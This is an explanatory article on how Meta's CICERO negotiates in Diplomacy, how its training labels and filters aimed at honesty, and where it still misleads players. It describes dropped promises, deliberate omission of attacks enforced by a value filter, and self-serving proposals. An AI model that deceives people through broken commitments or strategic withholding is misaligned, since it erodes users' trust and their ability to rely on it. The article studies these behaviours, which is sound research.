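# How Meta tried to keep CICERO truthful in Diplomacy, and why it still misled players

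## The game, the system and the promise of honesty

CICERO is an artificial intelligence system that plays the board game Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in written English. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced it in November 2022. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues claimed that it played at the level of strong human players while staying mostly honest, in a game where lying is common. League results support the claim about its play, but its honesty is harder to judge because that depends on how the system turns plans into sentences and on what counts as honest.

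### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer created Diplomacy in the 1950s. Seven players each run one European power of 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. The number of centres a player holds determines how many armies and fleets they can keep. Anyone who holds 18 centres wins outright.

Each turn a player gives every unit one order: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit's move or hold, or (for a fleet) convoy an army across water. A player's orders for the turn make up an action. All units have the same strength and there are no dice. When two units contest a region, the one with more support usually gets it, and if their support is equal, usually neither moves. A player alone therefore makes little headway against a neighbour. But a unit can also support another player's unit, and much of the negotiation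 in the game is about getting this support.

Before writing their orders, players negotiate privately in pairs and may discuss anything. All orders then take effect at once, and agreements are not binding. If Austria promises to support Italy's move into Bulgaria, Italy learns whether Austria kept its promise only when it is too late to change its own orders. The support also fails if Italy orders a different move from the one Austria expected, so a misunderstanding can do as much harm as a lie.

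Breaking a promise can greatly increase a player's score. In the games that CICERO played, if nobody had 18 centres by the end of the game year 1908, each player's share of the points was the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Suppose five players survive with 12, 8, 6, 4 and 4 centres. The leader has 35% of the centres and 52% of the points. If the leader then takes two centres from the player with 8, the leader's share of the points rises to 65% and the victim's falls from 23% to 12%. Such an attack works best across a border that the victim has left unguarded, and people leave borders unguarded when they trust their neighbours. Noam Brown, one of CICERO's makers, said on the podcast No Priors that players succeed only by working together, yet each of them always has an incentive to attack.

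### From a plan to a message

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the system with a short exchange in which CICERO plays Austria. CICERO has asked Italy to support an Austrian army's move into Bohemia. Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return, and CICERO has to answer.

A model that Meta trained on human games first estimates how likely each player is to choose each action, given the board and the conversation. These estimates are called the anchor policy. People do not do everything they talk about, so the planner, CICERO's strategic reasoning module, then adjusts the estimates towards actions that would serve each player's own interests. It uses the adjusted predictions to pick an action for CICERO, mainly by expected score, the share of the game's points that a player can expect from a position. In the illustration, this action includes moving the army in Vienna to Bohemia.

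The planner also picks an action for Italy, choosing the one that helps CICERO most from those Italy seems likely to take. Here, that is an order for the Italian unit in Tyrolia to support the move from Vienna. The two actions, with a rough guess at the following turn, form the "intent", which in this system means a list of orders in a computer's memory, not a state of mind.

The next component is the dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Meta started with a model trained on internet text and trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. The dialogue model uses the board, the conversation and the intent to write candidate messages that a person with those plans might send. To teach it how messages relate to plans, Meta first used a separate intent model to label each human message in the training data with a plan.

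Several filters then screen the candidates. The nonsense filter checks for corrupted, contradictory or out-of-place text, the correspondence filter for messages that make CICERO's planned action look less likely, and the value filter for messages that would lower its expected score. CICERO sends one of the surviving messages. In the illustration, it accepts Italy's proposal and reports that the Austrian unit in Serbia has orders to support the move from Greece to Bulgaria.

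CICERO recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and it plays the most recent one when the turn ends. A message from the first minute of a turn may therefore describe a plan that CICERO has since replaced. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), presented this constant revision as an aid to negotiation.

### The forty games

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered CICERO anonymously in 40 games of a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net, a site where people play Diplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and could finish a game within two hours. Over 72 hours of play, CICERO sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game, and faced 82 different people.

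CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%. A better comparison is with an equal share, 14.3%, and CICERO scored 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants that was part of the league.

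*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) includes the full table of scores, in which CICERO ranks 10th of 83 participants. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and luck matters a lot in a single game. Another had played 11 games and averaged 35%, so CICERO was not the best player in the league, but it came second among the 19 participants with at least five games.

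The opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the people in these games until the experiment was over. In an earlier experiment with a version of the game that had no conversation, several players had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it, and Meta expected the same to happen here. No message during the 40 games suggests that anyone thought they were playing with an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game. People therefore judged CICERO's promises as they would a person's. They also had to judge them quickly, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped CICERO's mistakes go unnoticed.

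### What Meta claimed about honesty, and why it wanted it

The paper's main claim about honesty is that Bakhtin and colleagues had controlled CICERO's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". CICERO writes its messages from the action it plans to play in the current turn, which they argue maximises both its honesty and its ability to coordinate. They concede that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, and they did not publish a count of promises kept and broken. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of CICERO's play, said that nobody had yet measured the system's ability to deceive. Some of the press coverage dropped the word "largely". Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, for example, said that CICERO does not lie.

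Meta wanted CICERO to be honest for practical reasons. To coordinate attacks, allies need accurate information about who is moving where, and they have to believe it. In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Brown said that beginners think Diplomacy is about deception, while experienced players say it is about trust. According to the same article, early versions of the program deceived people more openly and did poorly, but they improved once the researchers added filters to make them lie less. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, similarly told Vice that CICERO performed better when it did not lie, and that the language model first had to overcome all the human lying in its training data.

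This is plausible, but the public evidence for it is mostly the team's own recollection. The closest thing to a published test is a set of simulated games in which CICERO played six copies of a program that imitates human players. CICERO scored 32.0% with its intents and filters and 35.5% without them. Brown and colleagues do not count this against intents, because they found that the imitation program responded to how many friendly messages it got and hardly at all to their content, so an agent that talked more did better whatever it talked about. The simulations don't show whether honesty helps against people.

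If the team valued honesty because it wins games, that reason no longer applies when something else would help CICERO win more. This happens when CICERO gets an unexpected chance to attack an ally, or when answering a question fully would put it at a disadvantage.

### Three ways to mislead a player

Suppose CICERO plays France and has a fleet in Brest. England worries that this fleet will enter the English Channel, next to London. These three invented examples show how their conversation could go wrong.

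- **A false statement.** England asks about the fleet, and CICERO answers that it will stay in Brest. At that moment the planned action already sends it into the Channel.
- **A dropped promise.** CICERO answers that the fleet will sail to the Mid-Atlantic, and the planned action agrees. A minute later Germany offers to join an attack on England. The planner recomputes, and when the turn ends the fleet enters the Channel.
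- **A misleading truth.** England asks what France is up to, and CICERO answers that its army in Paris is going to Burgundy. The army does go to Burgundy. The answer leaves out the fleet, and England concludes that France is busy on land and leaves the Channel open.

In *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) say that an honest commitment has two parts: the speaker must mean it when making it, and must then keep it. These two requirements separate a false statement from a dropped promise. For a program like CICERO, "mean it" needs some interpretation, and the natural reading is that the message matches the action its planner has selected when the message is sent. Checking that requires the system's internal records. It is easier to check whether CICERO kept a commitment, because that requires only the messages and the orders.

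The statement that the fleet will stay in Brest fails the first part of the test, while the promise to sail to the Mid-Atlantic passes the first part but fails the second. England cannot tell them apart, because either way it reads a reassuring message and then finds a French fleet in the Channel. Both are broken commitments, meaning stated or agreed actions that the speaker does not carry out, whatever the reason.

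The answer about Burgundy passes both parts because CICERO committed to only one thing, meant it, and did it. Finding fault with the answer requires a broader standard than commitment. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they deliberately do not require the machine to have beliefs or goals of its own. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* also treats deception as broader than lying, and notes that some top Diplomacy players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue.

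Most of Meta's honesty measures targeted false statements. Before training the intent model, the team removed the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies, so that the labels would follow what a message said even where the human who wrote it had lied. During play, CICERO's half of the intent is its real planned action, and the planner proposes only one such action at a time, "to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behavior", as Brown and colleagues explain. The correspondence filter is meant to catch messages that still stray from the plan. The nonsense filter is more for keeping messages sensible than for keeping them truthful, although it can catch CICERO contradicting something it said earlier.

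No part of the design directly addressed dropped promises. When two actions looked about equally good, the planner favoured the one that fitted the conversation, but it could abandon a promise for a better move. A change of plan did not by itself prompt a correction, because the module that decided when to write, and to whom, used the board and the conversation as inputs but not the intent. The team knew that CICERO did not always follow through. In December 2022, the Reddit account MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO "may change its mind" but does not intentionally lie. That statement addresses only the first part of the test, not the second.

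The value filter makes CICERO more likely to mislead players with true statements, because it is designed to block messages that would lower CICERO's expected score, such as one warning England about the fleet. Brown was open about this, telling Popular Science that the filters remove "the most extreme forms of deception" and that the program will at times strategically leave things out. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classes CICERO as deceptive on these grounds. The paper acknowledges that Meta engineered the system towards honesty, but judges CICERO by what it leads other players to accept, in a game that punishes anyone who discloses a hostile plan.

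Goff told Vice that CICERO tended not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. He also said the team found that it performed better even when it announced its attacks to the victim. If that finding holds in general, the value filter guarded against a smaller danger than its designers supposed.

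## Labelling human messages with the plans they express

To train the dialogue model, Meta needed messages paired with plans. It had nearly 13 million human messages and the orders players submitted afterward, but no record of what anyone was planning at the time. The team had to infer a plan for every message, and the simplest method would have taught CICERO to lie.

### Why the orders played are poor labels

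The simplest way to label a message is with the orders its sender and recipient submitted at the end of the turn. Bakhtin and colleagues rejected this because those orders may not match the plan in the message. The sender may have lied, or may have changed plans after a later message.

Meta defined the intent of a message as the actions that the sender and the recipient would most likely take, in this turn and the next few, if nobody wrote anything more. This keeps plans that change after later messages from affecting the label, but it doesn't correct for lies. If England promises France support while planning to attack, England's most likely action after the promise is still the attack. To label messages with the plans they express, Meta needed a model that predicts what players would do if their messages were truthful.

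Human players lie often enough for this to matter. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues had the players in 12 games mark every message they sent as truthful or a lie, and every message they received as believable or suspect. Senders marked about 5% of the 17,289 messages as lies. A lie was a statement that the sender knew to be false and made in order to deceive, and a long message that mixed truth with lies counted as a lie. One player per game could win $10 for the most successful lies, so people may have lied a little more than usual.

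Nobody labelled the lies in Meta's training data. If players lied at a similar rate there, the data would contain around 600,000 lies. Strong players probably wrote fewer than their share, since MetaAI_Official noted that the best players lie very rarely.

### Finding lies by the complaints they cause

The intent model is a language model that Meta trained to predict a player's orders from the board and the conversation. If Meta had trained it on every turn, it would have learned how often people break their word. When an English fleet sits next to an undefended French port, for example, England sometimes promises help and then attacks, and a model that has seen enough of these turns will start to predict the attack. Meta therefore wanted to train the intent model only on turns in which people had done what they said they would.

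That meant finding the lies, which are hard to detect from a message's wording. Senders marked 207 messages as lies in the two games that Peskov and colleagues set aside for testing. The recipients suspected 42 of them, the best lie-detection program caught 38, and 137 were missed by both. *PU-Lie* (2025), a later attempt at the same task, names the rarity of lies as a main difficulty.

Meta used hindsight instead. Once a turn is over, everyone can see what the others ordered, and a player who has been fooled is likely to say so. Brown and colleagues turned this into a "lie score" for each turn:

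$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the game in turn *t*, *D*ₜ is that turn's conversation, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state at the start of the next turn. *M* is a list of accusing messages, such as "you lied to me last turn". *P* is the probability that player *i* would send the accusation *m* to player *j* at the start of the next turn. It comes from a dialogue model that Meta trained without intents, because the intents did not exist yet.

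The sum includes every accusation on the list because it doesn't matter which words the victim would choose. The maximum then takes the pair of players with the highest total, so one betrayed player is enough to give the whole turn a high score, however honest everyone else was. Suppose the list has two accusations, and England has just broken a promise to France. The model might give a 3% chance that France opens with the first and a 1% chance that it opens with the second. If no other pair has a higher total, the turn scores 4%.

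Bakhtin and colleagues call this a "zero-shot" lie detector, meaning it worked without any examples of known lies. Meta dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, the truthful subset.

The score doesn't distinguish a liar from someone who changed their mind or mistyped an order, since the victim may be equally angry with all of them. That hardly matters here, because a turn in which a player's messages and orders didn't match is a bad example for the intent model whatever the reason. Meta still had 95% of the turns, so it could lose some good ones without much harm.

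Leaving lies in is the more serious error, and Meta probably left in most of them. Its 5% is a cut-off for turns, not an estimate of how much people lie, whereas the 5% in Peskov and colleagues' games is the share of messages that were lies. The games in Meta's data average about 320 messages. If they lasted 16 negotiating turns, the scheduled length of CICERO's league games, each turn would have 20 messages and, at Peskov and colleagues' rate, about one lie. Lies cluster, so many turns will have none, but far more than one turn in 20 is likely to contain one. Brown and colleagues cite Peskov and colleagues' data but published no test of the lie score against known lies.

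### From a message to a label

After training the intent model, Meta used it to label the messages. To label a message from England to France, for example, the team gave the model the conversation only up to and including that message, so that later changes of plan would not affect the label.

They then added two made-up messages, one from England to France and one from France to England, that both read "I've entered those orders." These agreement messages made it look as though the two players had settled on whatever the last real message said. They used the orders that the model predicted from this altered conversation as the label.

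The model made separate predictions for the two players. For England, the sender, it used all of England's conversations up to that moment. For France, it used only the messages between France and England, which made it more likely to treat France as coordinating with England alone. The predictions covered play through the end of the next turn in which units could move.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of the cut-off with a short negotiation. England asks whether France would like the fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France says no, because that army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move. If both players keep to this, the orders played fit England's last message but not its first. The intent model gives each message its own label. After England's question, it predicts that the French army stays in Belgium with the fleet's support.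 After England's last message, it predicts that the army moves to Holland with the fleet's support. That message doesn't mention Holland, so the model has to get the destination from France's earlier message.

The agreement messages are most useful for requests, which the recipient might refuse. In one message that the team labelled by hand, a player asks, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" The team wanted the label to be the move from Munich to Burgundy, whether or not the recipient made it. This departs from the formal definition of intent, because the recipient may well have been more likely to refuse. But it suits the purpose, since CICERO would later need to ask for a move when its plan included it.

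### One lie, two labels

An invented example shows how the procedure labels a lie. England has a fleet in the English Channel, and France has an army in Burgundy. Germany holds Belgium, and France has left its port of Brest empty. England writes to France, "I'll support you into Belgium." France orders the attack on Belgium. England instead sends its fleet into Brest, and the French attack fails for lack of support.

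| Source of the label | English fleet in the Channel | French army in Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| Orders played | Moves to Brest | Moves to Belgium |
| Intent model | Supports Burgundy to Belgium | Moves to Belgium |

With the first label, the dialogue model learns that a player who plans to take Brest offers France help in Belgium. After enough examples like this, it would accurately imitate human deception and write friendly offers to the players CICERO was about to attack.

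With the second label, the model learns that a player who plans to support France into Belgium offers to do so. It would learn the same thing from an honest England that sent the same message. The label leaves out the attack on Brest, so the example no longer links a hostile plan to a friendly message.

This works only if the intent model predicts that England will do what it wrote. The model's input includes the board as well as the conversation, so it has the information that Brest is empty. If it has trained on many turns in which players in England's position broke their promises, it may predict the move to Brest despite England's message. The message then gets the first label, and the dialogue model trains on an example of lying. Training the intent model on the truthful subset makes this less likely.

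### The test on 194 messages

To check how well the labels matched the messages, team members wrote down by hand the orders expressed in each of 194 messages, then counted how often the model's prediction contained those orders. Brown and colleagues report the results as percentages, so readers can work out roughly how many predictions missed.

| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the hand-labelled orders | Misses out of 194 |
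|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77% | about 45 |
| Started from a dialogue model | 87% | about 25 |
| With agreement messages added | 93% | about 14 |
| Trained on the truthful subset | 97% | about 6 |

Each row keeps the improvements from the rows above it. The largest gain came from starting with a model that had already been trained to write Diplomacy messages. Players abbreviate and leave a lot unsaid, so this training probably helped the model identify which units and regions a message was about.

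Meta added the truthful subset last, and it corrected about eight messages, more than half of the errors left by the earlier improvements. Eight messages are not many to judge from, and the subset's share of the gain might have been larger or smaller if Meta had added it first.

The 97% figure measures how often a label contains the orders that a reader would find in the message, not whether the sender was honest. England's false promise about Belgium would count as a success if the label showed the fleet supporting the French army. The test does not cover CICERO's own messages or whether it kept its promises.

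The test also doesn't show how often the intent model labelled lies with the plans they expressed, which the procedure required it to do. Brown and colleagues don't say how many of the 194 messages were lies. If the share was about 5%, there were around ten, too few to tell how the model handled them. A prediction passed if it contained the hand-labelled orders, so the test didn't check the orders for units that the message didn't mention. A full label covers every unit that both players have, and the model guessed the orders for most of those units from the board and the rest of the conversation.

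### The dialogue model still trained on the lies

Accounts of CICERO often say that Meta removed deceptive messages from its training data. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* states that Meta excluded deceptive data and trained the dialogue model on a truthful subset. Park and colleagues write that Meta trained CICERO on a truthful subset, without saying which part of CICERO they mean. Bakhtin and colleagues are easy to misread on this point because they mention the subset in a passage about preparing the dialogue model's training data.

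Meta trained only the intent model on the truthful subset, and did not use that model in play. It trained the dialogue model on all the human messages except 20,563 that the team set aside to check the model's progress. Brown and colleagues say that they annotated every message in the training data. England's promise about Belgium would therefore have stayed in that data, labelled as if England meant it.

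Even the intent model's training data included lies. The model first learned to predict Diplomacy messages in the same way as the dialogue model, apparently from the full set of messages. Meta limited the data to the truthful subset only at the next stage, when the model learned to connect conversations with orders.

Unlike deletion, relabelling can handle lies that nobody has detected. The lie score probably found only a minority of lies. If Meta had deleted those and labelled the remaining messages with the orders played, every undetected lie would have trained the dialogue model to write false promises when the plan was to attack. The intent model treats all messages as though the players had agreed and were about to act, so it can give even an undetected lie a harmless label.

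Relabelling also keeps useful text. A good lie about support reads exactly like a sincere offer of support, which CICERO needed to be able to make.

The drawback is that the dialogue model learned to imitate human messages, including the promises players used to deceive each other. Given a false plan, it would write a convincing false promise. Truthful messages therefore depended on CICERO giving the model a true plan during play, and on the model's messages matching that plan.

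### What the lie score and the labels miss

The lie score finds lies that a victim would complain about at the start of the next turn, but many lies don't prompt one of these complaints.

Some lies are about other players. England might tell France that Germany is about to attack Burgundy when Germany has no such plan. None of England's own orders will contradict this, and when the attack doesn't come, France may think that Germany changed its mind. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, people marked their own deceptive messages, which included lies about other players and hedging about the state of an alliance.

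The labels don't correct such a lie either. They contain orders for only the sender and the recipient, so England's message about Germany is labelled with English and French orders, and the false report stays in the text as something a player with those orders might say. Bakhtin and colleagues considered including third parties' actions in the intent. They decided against richer intents because these would be harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model inputs unlike those it had trained on.

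Other lies go unnoticed. In the games reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, people sent each other 45 messages that they marked as lies, and the recipients spotted five. These figures overstate the problem for the lie score, because the recipients had to judge each message as it arrived, while the score also reflects what happened afterwards. A broken promise of support usually becomes obvious once everyone's orders are public, but a lie about what someone told Turkey in private may never be discovered.

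False reassurance is difficult to detect because the betrayal can come several turns later. In one of Peskov and colleagues' games, Italy proposed a long-term alliance to England against France, mixing several small truths with one large lie. Italy encouraged England to attack its own ally Germany, and turned on England after it did. A score based only on the next turn can't flag the deception while the victim is still satisfied. When the victim finally accuses the liar, the accusation counts against the latest turn, and the reassuring messages from earlier turns stay in the truthful subset. Peskov and colleagues also found that recipients tended to miss lies such as promises of long-term alliance and long apologies.

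Some of these lies have nothing to do with orders. In another game, the player running Germany won Austria's trust with an invented story about having been a Boy Scout in Maine. No set of orders would make this story true, so no label can make the message honest.

Even when players are honest, much of what they write has no definite connection to a move. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, annotators marked the moves expressed in each of 8,878 utterances from human games. They found none in 4,412, about half. Meta's procedure gave every message a full set of orders anyway. For "I've always trusted you", these are just the orders the intent model predicts for two players on good terms, and the dialogue model then learned to associate those orders with such messages.

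## Writing messages from a plan

Once every human message had a plan attached, Meta could train the dialogue model to write messages that fit a plan. During a game, the planner supplies the plan, and the dialogue model puts it into English. Whether a message is true when CICERO sends it depends on what the plan contains and how closely the dialogue model follows it.

### Learning what people write when they have a plan

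A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it estimates how likely every possible next token is. If Meta had trained the model on the messages and the board alone, it would have learned what people tend to write in a given situation. The dialogue model instead learned what people tend to write in that situation when they have a particular plan. For each human message, training minimises a quantity that Brown and colleagues write as:

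$$L = -\sum_{k} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}, z)$$

Here *y* is the message, *y*ₖ is its *k*th token and *y*₍<ₖ₎ are the tokens before it. The context, *x*, includes the sender's conversations with all six other players, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating, and *z* is the intent. The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to the words the person wrote, so the model learns to use anything in *x* or *z* that helps predict them. If the intent label includes a French army's move to Holland, "Holland" becomes a better guess for the next word. This only works if the labels usually match the messages, because otherwise the model would learn to ignore the labels.

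The model receives the intent as text, in the game's notation for orders. In a made-up training example, the planned orders send a Turkish fleet from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea with the support of an Austrian fleet in Greece. The model has to predict a message in which Turkey asks for that support and says it can't have Italy in the Aegean.

In a game there is no human message to label, so the intent has to come from somewhere else. Brown and colleagues use an identity from probability theory to show what the choice involves:

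$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The last term, *P*(*z* | *x*), is the probability that a person in this situation would write about plan *z*. If CICERO drew its plans from that distribution, it would write like the people in the data and suggest the moves they would suggest, including the bad ones. Meta replaced this distribution with the planner's choice and left the other term unchanged, so CICERO's wording still imitates people. It imitates players in about the top fifth, because Meta always set the skill rating to its maximum.

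With this division of labour, the dialogue model also doesn't have to work out which moves are legal or wise. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the general point that writing a credible message and selecting a useful action are different objectives.

### Three plans for England

Bakhtin and colleagues demonstrate the effect with CICERO playing England. They give the dialogue model three different plans for the same position and, for each plan, show a message to each of three neighbours.

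| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall | Asks about Germany's opening and mentions a chance at Belgium |
| Convoy an army to Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks if Russia minds an English army in Norway |
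| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium, to keep Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks if Germany will block Russia | Asks if Russia minds an English army in Norway |

The messages to France follow the plan closely. England asks for help when it wants Belgium for itself and offers help when it wants France to have Belgium. Bakhtin and colleagues say all the messages are consistent with the intended actions, and England doesn't use any of them to announce a move it isn't going to make.

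The second plan shows that a message can be consistent with a plan and still leave out a hostile move. England tells Germany about the Barents Sea, which borders Russia's northern coast, but asks Russia only about Norway. Russia gets the same message, word for word, under the third plan, which doesn't include the Barents Sea, so it can't tell from the message which plan England has. The intent included the hostile move but didn't specify which orders to mention to whom. The dialogue model determined that by imitating people, who seldom warn the players they are about to attack.

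### How CICERO fills in the intent

An intent covers the current turn through the next turn in which units can move. CICERO uses different methods to fill in its own action, the recipient's action and the later actions.

**CICERO's own action** is the one that the planner has currently chosen to play. If Meta had instead used whichever action would have the best effect on the listener, CICERO would have been designed to bluff. Using the real action keeps messages truthful, but it can also reveal an attack. To keep the plan close to the conversation, Meta had the planner always consider at least one action that a person might have talked about at that point.

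The fast league games weakened the link between message and plan a little. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, so Meta used a separate machine for each conversation and another to update CICERO's orders. The machine writing to France did not restart when Germany sent a message. If Germany's message changed CICERO's plan, France could receive a message that matched the old plan.

**The recipient's action.** CICERO needs something to propose to the other player, and it has two sources of candidates. One is the planner's prediction of what the recipient will do. The other is an imitation model, which Meta trained to predict the plan that a person's next message would express. An action *a* qualifies if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely action, according to both:

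$$\pi(a) \geq 0.1 \times \max_{a'} \pi(a')$$

*π* stands for the probabilities from either source. Of the actions that pass both tests, CICERO picks the one that gives it the highest expected score, assuming it plays its own intended action. If no action passes both, it uses the imitation model's most likely action.

Suppose CICERO is England and is writing to France. In this invented example, each row stands for a full set of French orders.

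| French action | Planner's prediction | Imitation model | CICERO's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Belgium | 50% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Move against Germany | 30% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Support England into Belgium | 10% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Send every unit south | 8% | 2% | 0.22 |
| Leave Brest open to England | 1% | 5% | 0.25 |

The cut-offs are 5% for the planner and 4% for the imitation model. Leaving Brest open would help CICERO most, but the planner gives it a probability of only 1%. Sending every unit south misses the imitation model's cut-off because people would hardly ever talk about it in this position. Of the three actions left, CICERO chooses French support into Belgium and asks for it, although it estimates that France is five times as likely to take Belgium for itself.

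The planner's test removes proposals that France has no reason to accept, and the imitation model's test removes those that would sound odd and are rare in the dialogue model's training data. Without the final step, CICERO could only describe what it predicted France would do anyway.

The recipient's half of the intent is therefore a proposal, not a forecast, which CICERO chooses for its own benefit. In a Reddit exchange with ClayStep, the Meta team, posting as MetaAI_Official, explained that CICERO's suggestions were good because the planner had found them to be good moves for the other player. Many probably were, since the planner gives more weight to actions that benefit the recipient. But an action can also qualify because the recipient already seems likely to play it, even if it is a mistake. CICERO could then encourage the mistake without writing anything false about its own plans.

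CICERO gets both players' later actions from the imitation model, not the planner. It gives the model their two actions for the current turn and takes the most likely continuation. Brown and colleagues argue that this saves time and that finding the best action matters less for later turns because future positions are uncertain. The argument about time is strong because players have five minutes to negotiate.

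When CICERO makes a promise about next turn, its planner has not yet planned that turn, and it will start afresh when the turn comes. If meaning a promise requires the message to match an action that the planner has already selected, CICERO can't mean "I'll support you next turn".

The imitation model may also make CICERO sound more dependable than it is. The model learned from Meta's labels, which treat false promises as sincere, so its predictions for the next turn are closer to what people say they will do than to what they do. The planner replaces the predictions for the current turn with the moves it chooses, but those for later turns stay in the intent.

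### The richer intents that Meta rejected

Meta considered extending the intent to include the actions of third parties, the orders a message should focus on, and the message's tone. Each addition would have let the planner control something that the dialogue model now decides by imitation. Specifying the focus, for example, would have let the planner decide whether England's message to Russia mentioned the Barents Sea.

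The objections that applied to third parties also applied here. For example, there is no record of what tone a player was aiming for, and the planner, which compares actions by expected score, cannot calculate the score of a friendlier tone.

These are good engineering reasons, but not all of them support honesty. A planner that could choose what a message focuses on could warn an ally, or hide an attack more reliably than imitation does.

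### How well the messages fit the plan

To test the effect of intents, Meta compared the dialogue model with two simpler versions. One had the board and recent orders but no intent, and the other, a plain language model, had only the conversation. Two expert Diplomacy players rated unfiltered messages from all three in 126 situations. They judged whether each message was consistent with the state of the game, whether it was consistent with the plan for the next actions, and whether it was notably good by the standard of an average human player.

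| Version | Consistent with the plan | Consistent with the game state | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 76.19% | 61.90% | 20.64% | 8.02 |
| With game state added | 83.33% | 84.13% | 29.37% | 7.94 |
| With intents added (CICERO) | 92.86% | 87.30% | 37.30% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real human messages. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Adding intents reduced perplexity three times as much as adding the game state had, which shows that the model used information in the intent labels to predict the messages.

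A message like "How are you today?" is consistent with any plan because it doesn't express one. This helps explain why the plain language model scored surprisingly well on plan consistency without access to the plan. The errors are more informative than the successes. Of the plain model's 126 messages, 30 conflicted with the plan, compared with 21 when the game state was added and 9 with intents. Intents removed more than half of the remaining conflicts with the plan, but only reduced conflicts with the game state from 20 to 16.

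Both raters had co-written the paper. They knew that a model had written every message but not which version, so they could not easily have favoured CICERO's. They had also picked the 126 situations, from human games that Meta had kept out of training, because they found them interesting. Interesting positions may produce more errors than routine ones. In five games that an early version of CICERO played against people, annotators found that 20 of 1,013 messages (2%) did not match its intent. The 7% from the ratings is also uncertain, because with only 126 messages the true rate for such situations could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 13%.

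No experiment shows what difference intents made to human opponents. MetaAI_Official wrote that the team never tried a model without intents on people, because it would probably have frustrated players and they would soon have recognised it as an AI. A later paper, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), does include negotiators of roughly that kind. Its language models write messages from the board, the latest orders and the conversation, an approach the paper traces to CICERO, but the inputs it lists don't include planned orders.

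The nine conflicting messages show that the intent influences the dialogue model but doesn't bind it. The plan is one part of a long input, and if the rest of the conversation strongly favors another message, that message can still be the most likely output. Goff wrote in MetaAI_Official's Reddit session that CICERO only "lied" by accident, when its plans changed after it had sent a message. The ratings suggest another kind of accident, in which the message already conflicted with the plan when CICERO sent it.

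### What an intent cannot express

Orders are only part of what players discuss. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports that most messages are about past, current and future turns, alliances, or what third parties have said and done. When CICERO writes about anything other than the moves in its intent, it relies on the rest of its input and on its imitation of people.

The most important omission from the notation is alliances. It has an order for supporting a neighbour's army, but no way to record an agreement to stay allied with that neighbour until 1905. CICERO can still propose an alliance, because the people in its data often did, but the intent doesn't record whether the planner will treat the other player as an ally. The planner considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and doesn't model how a message would affect a relationship over the game.

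Meta also encouraged such offers, probably without meaning to. Before CICERO wrote its first message of a game, the system added two messages by Diplomacy experts to its input as examples of style. In one of the examples that Brown and colleagues print, Austria tells Germany that it likes to see Germany do well and asks to hear of any way it can help. Raters preferred the openings written with these examples in 73% of 121 comparisons. Brown and colleagues say the examples affected only the style, while the intent still controlled the substance, but an open-ended offer of help contains no orders for an intent to control.

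An agreement to keep a region empty falls partly inside the intent. Training linked promises to keep Galicia demilitarised with orders that leave it empty in the current turn. But players usually expect the agreement to last, and the intent ends with the next turn. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a reader's suggestion that when CICERO makes such a promise, it may not be making a commitment at all, only producing a phrase that winning players use in such positions. That goes too far for the current turn, but it is about right for the turns after the intent ends.

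The dialogue model also lacks the planner's reasons. CICERO prefers one move to another mainly because its expected score is higher, but the dialogue model never receives the scores. In the training example, Turkey wanted support because it couldn't allow Italy in the Aegean. When CICERO gives a reason like this, it is one a person might have had, and it matches the planner's calculation only by luck. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents gave CICERO little control over explanations, questions or the strategic release of information.

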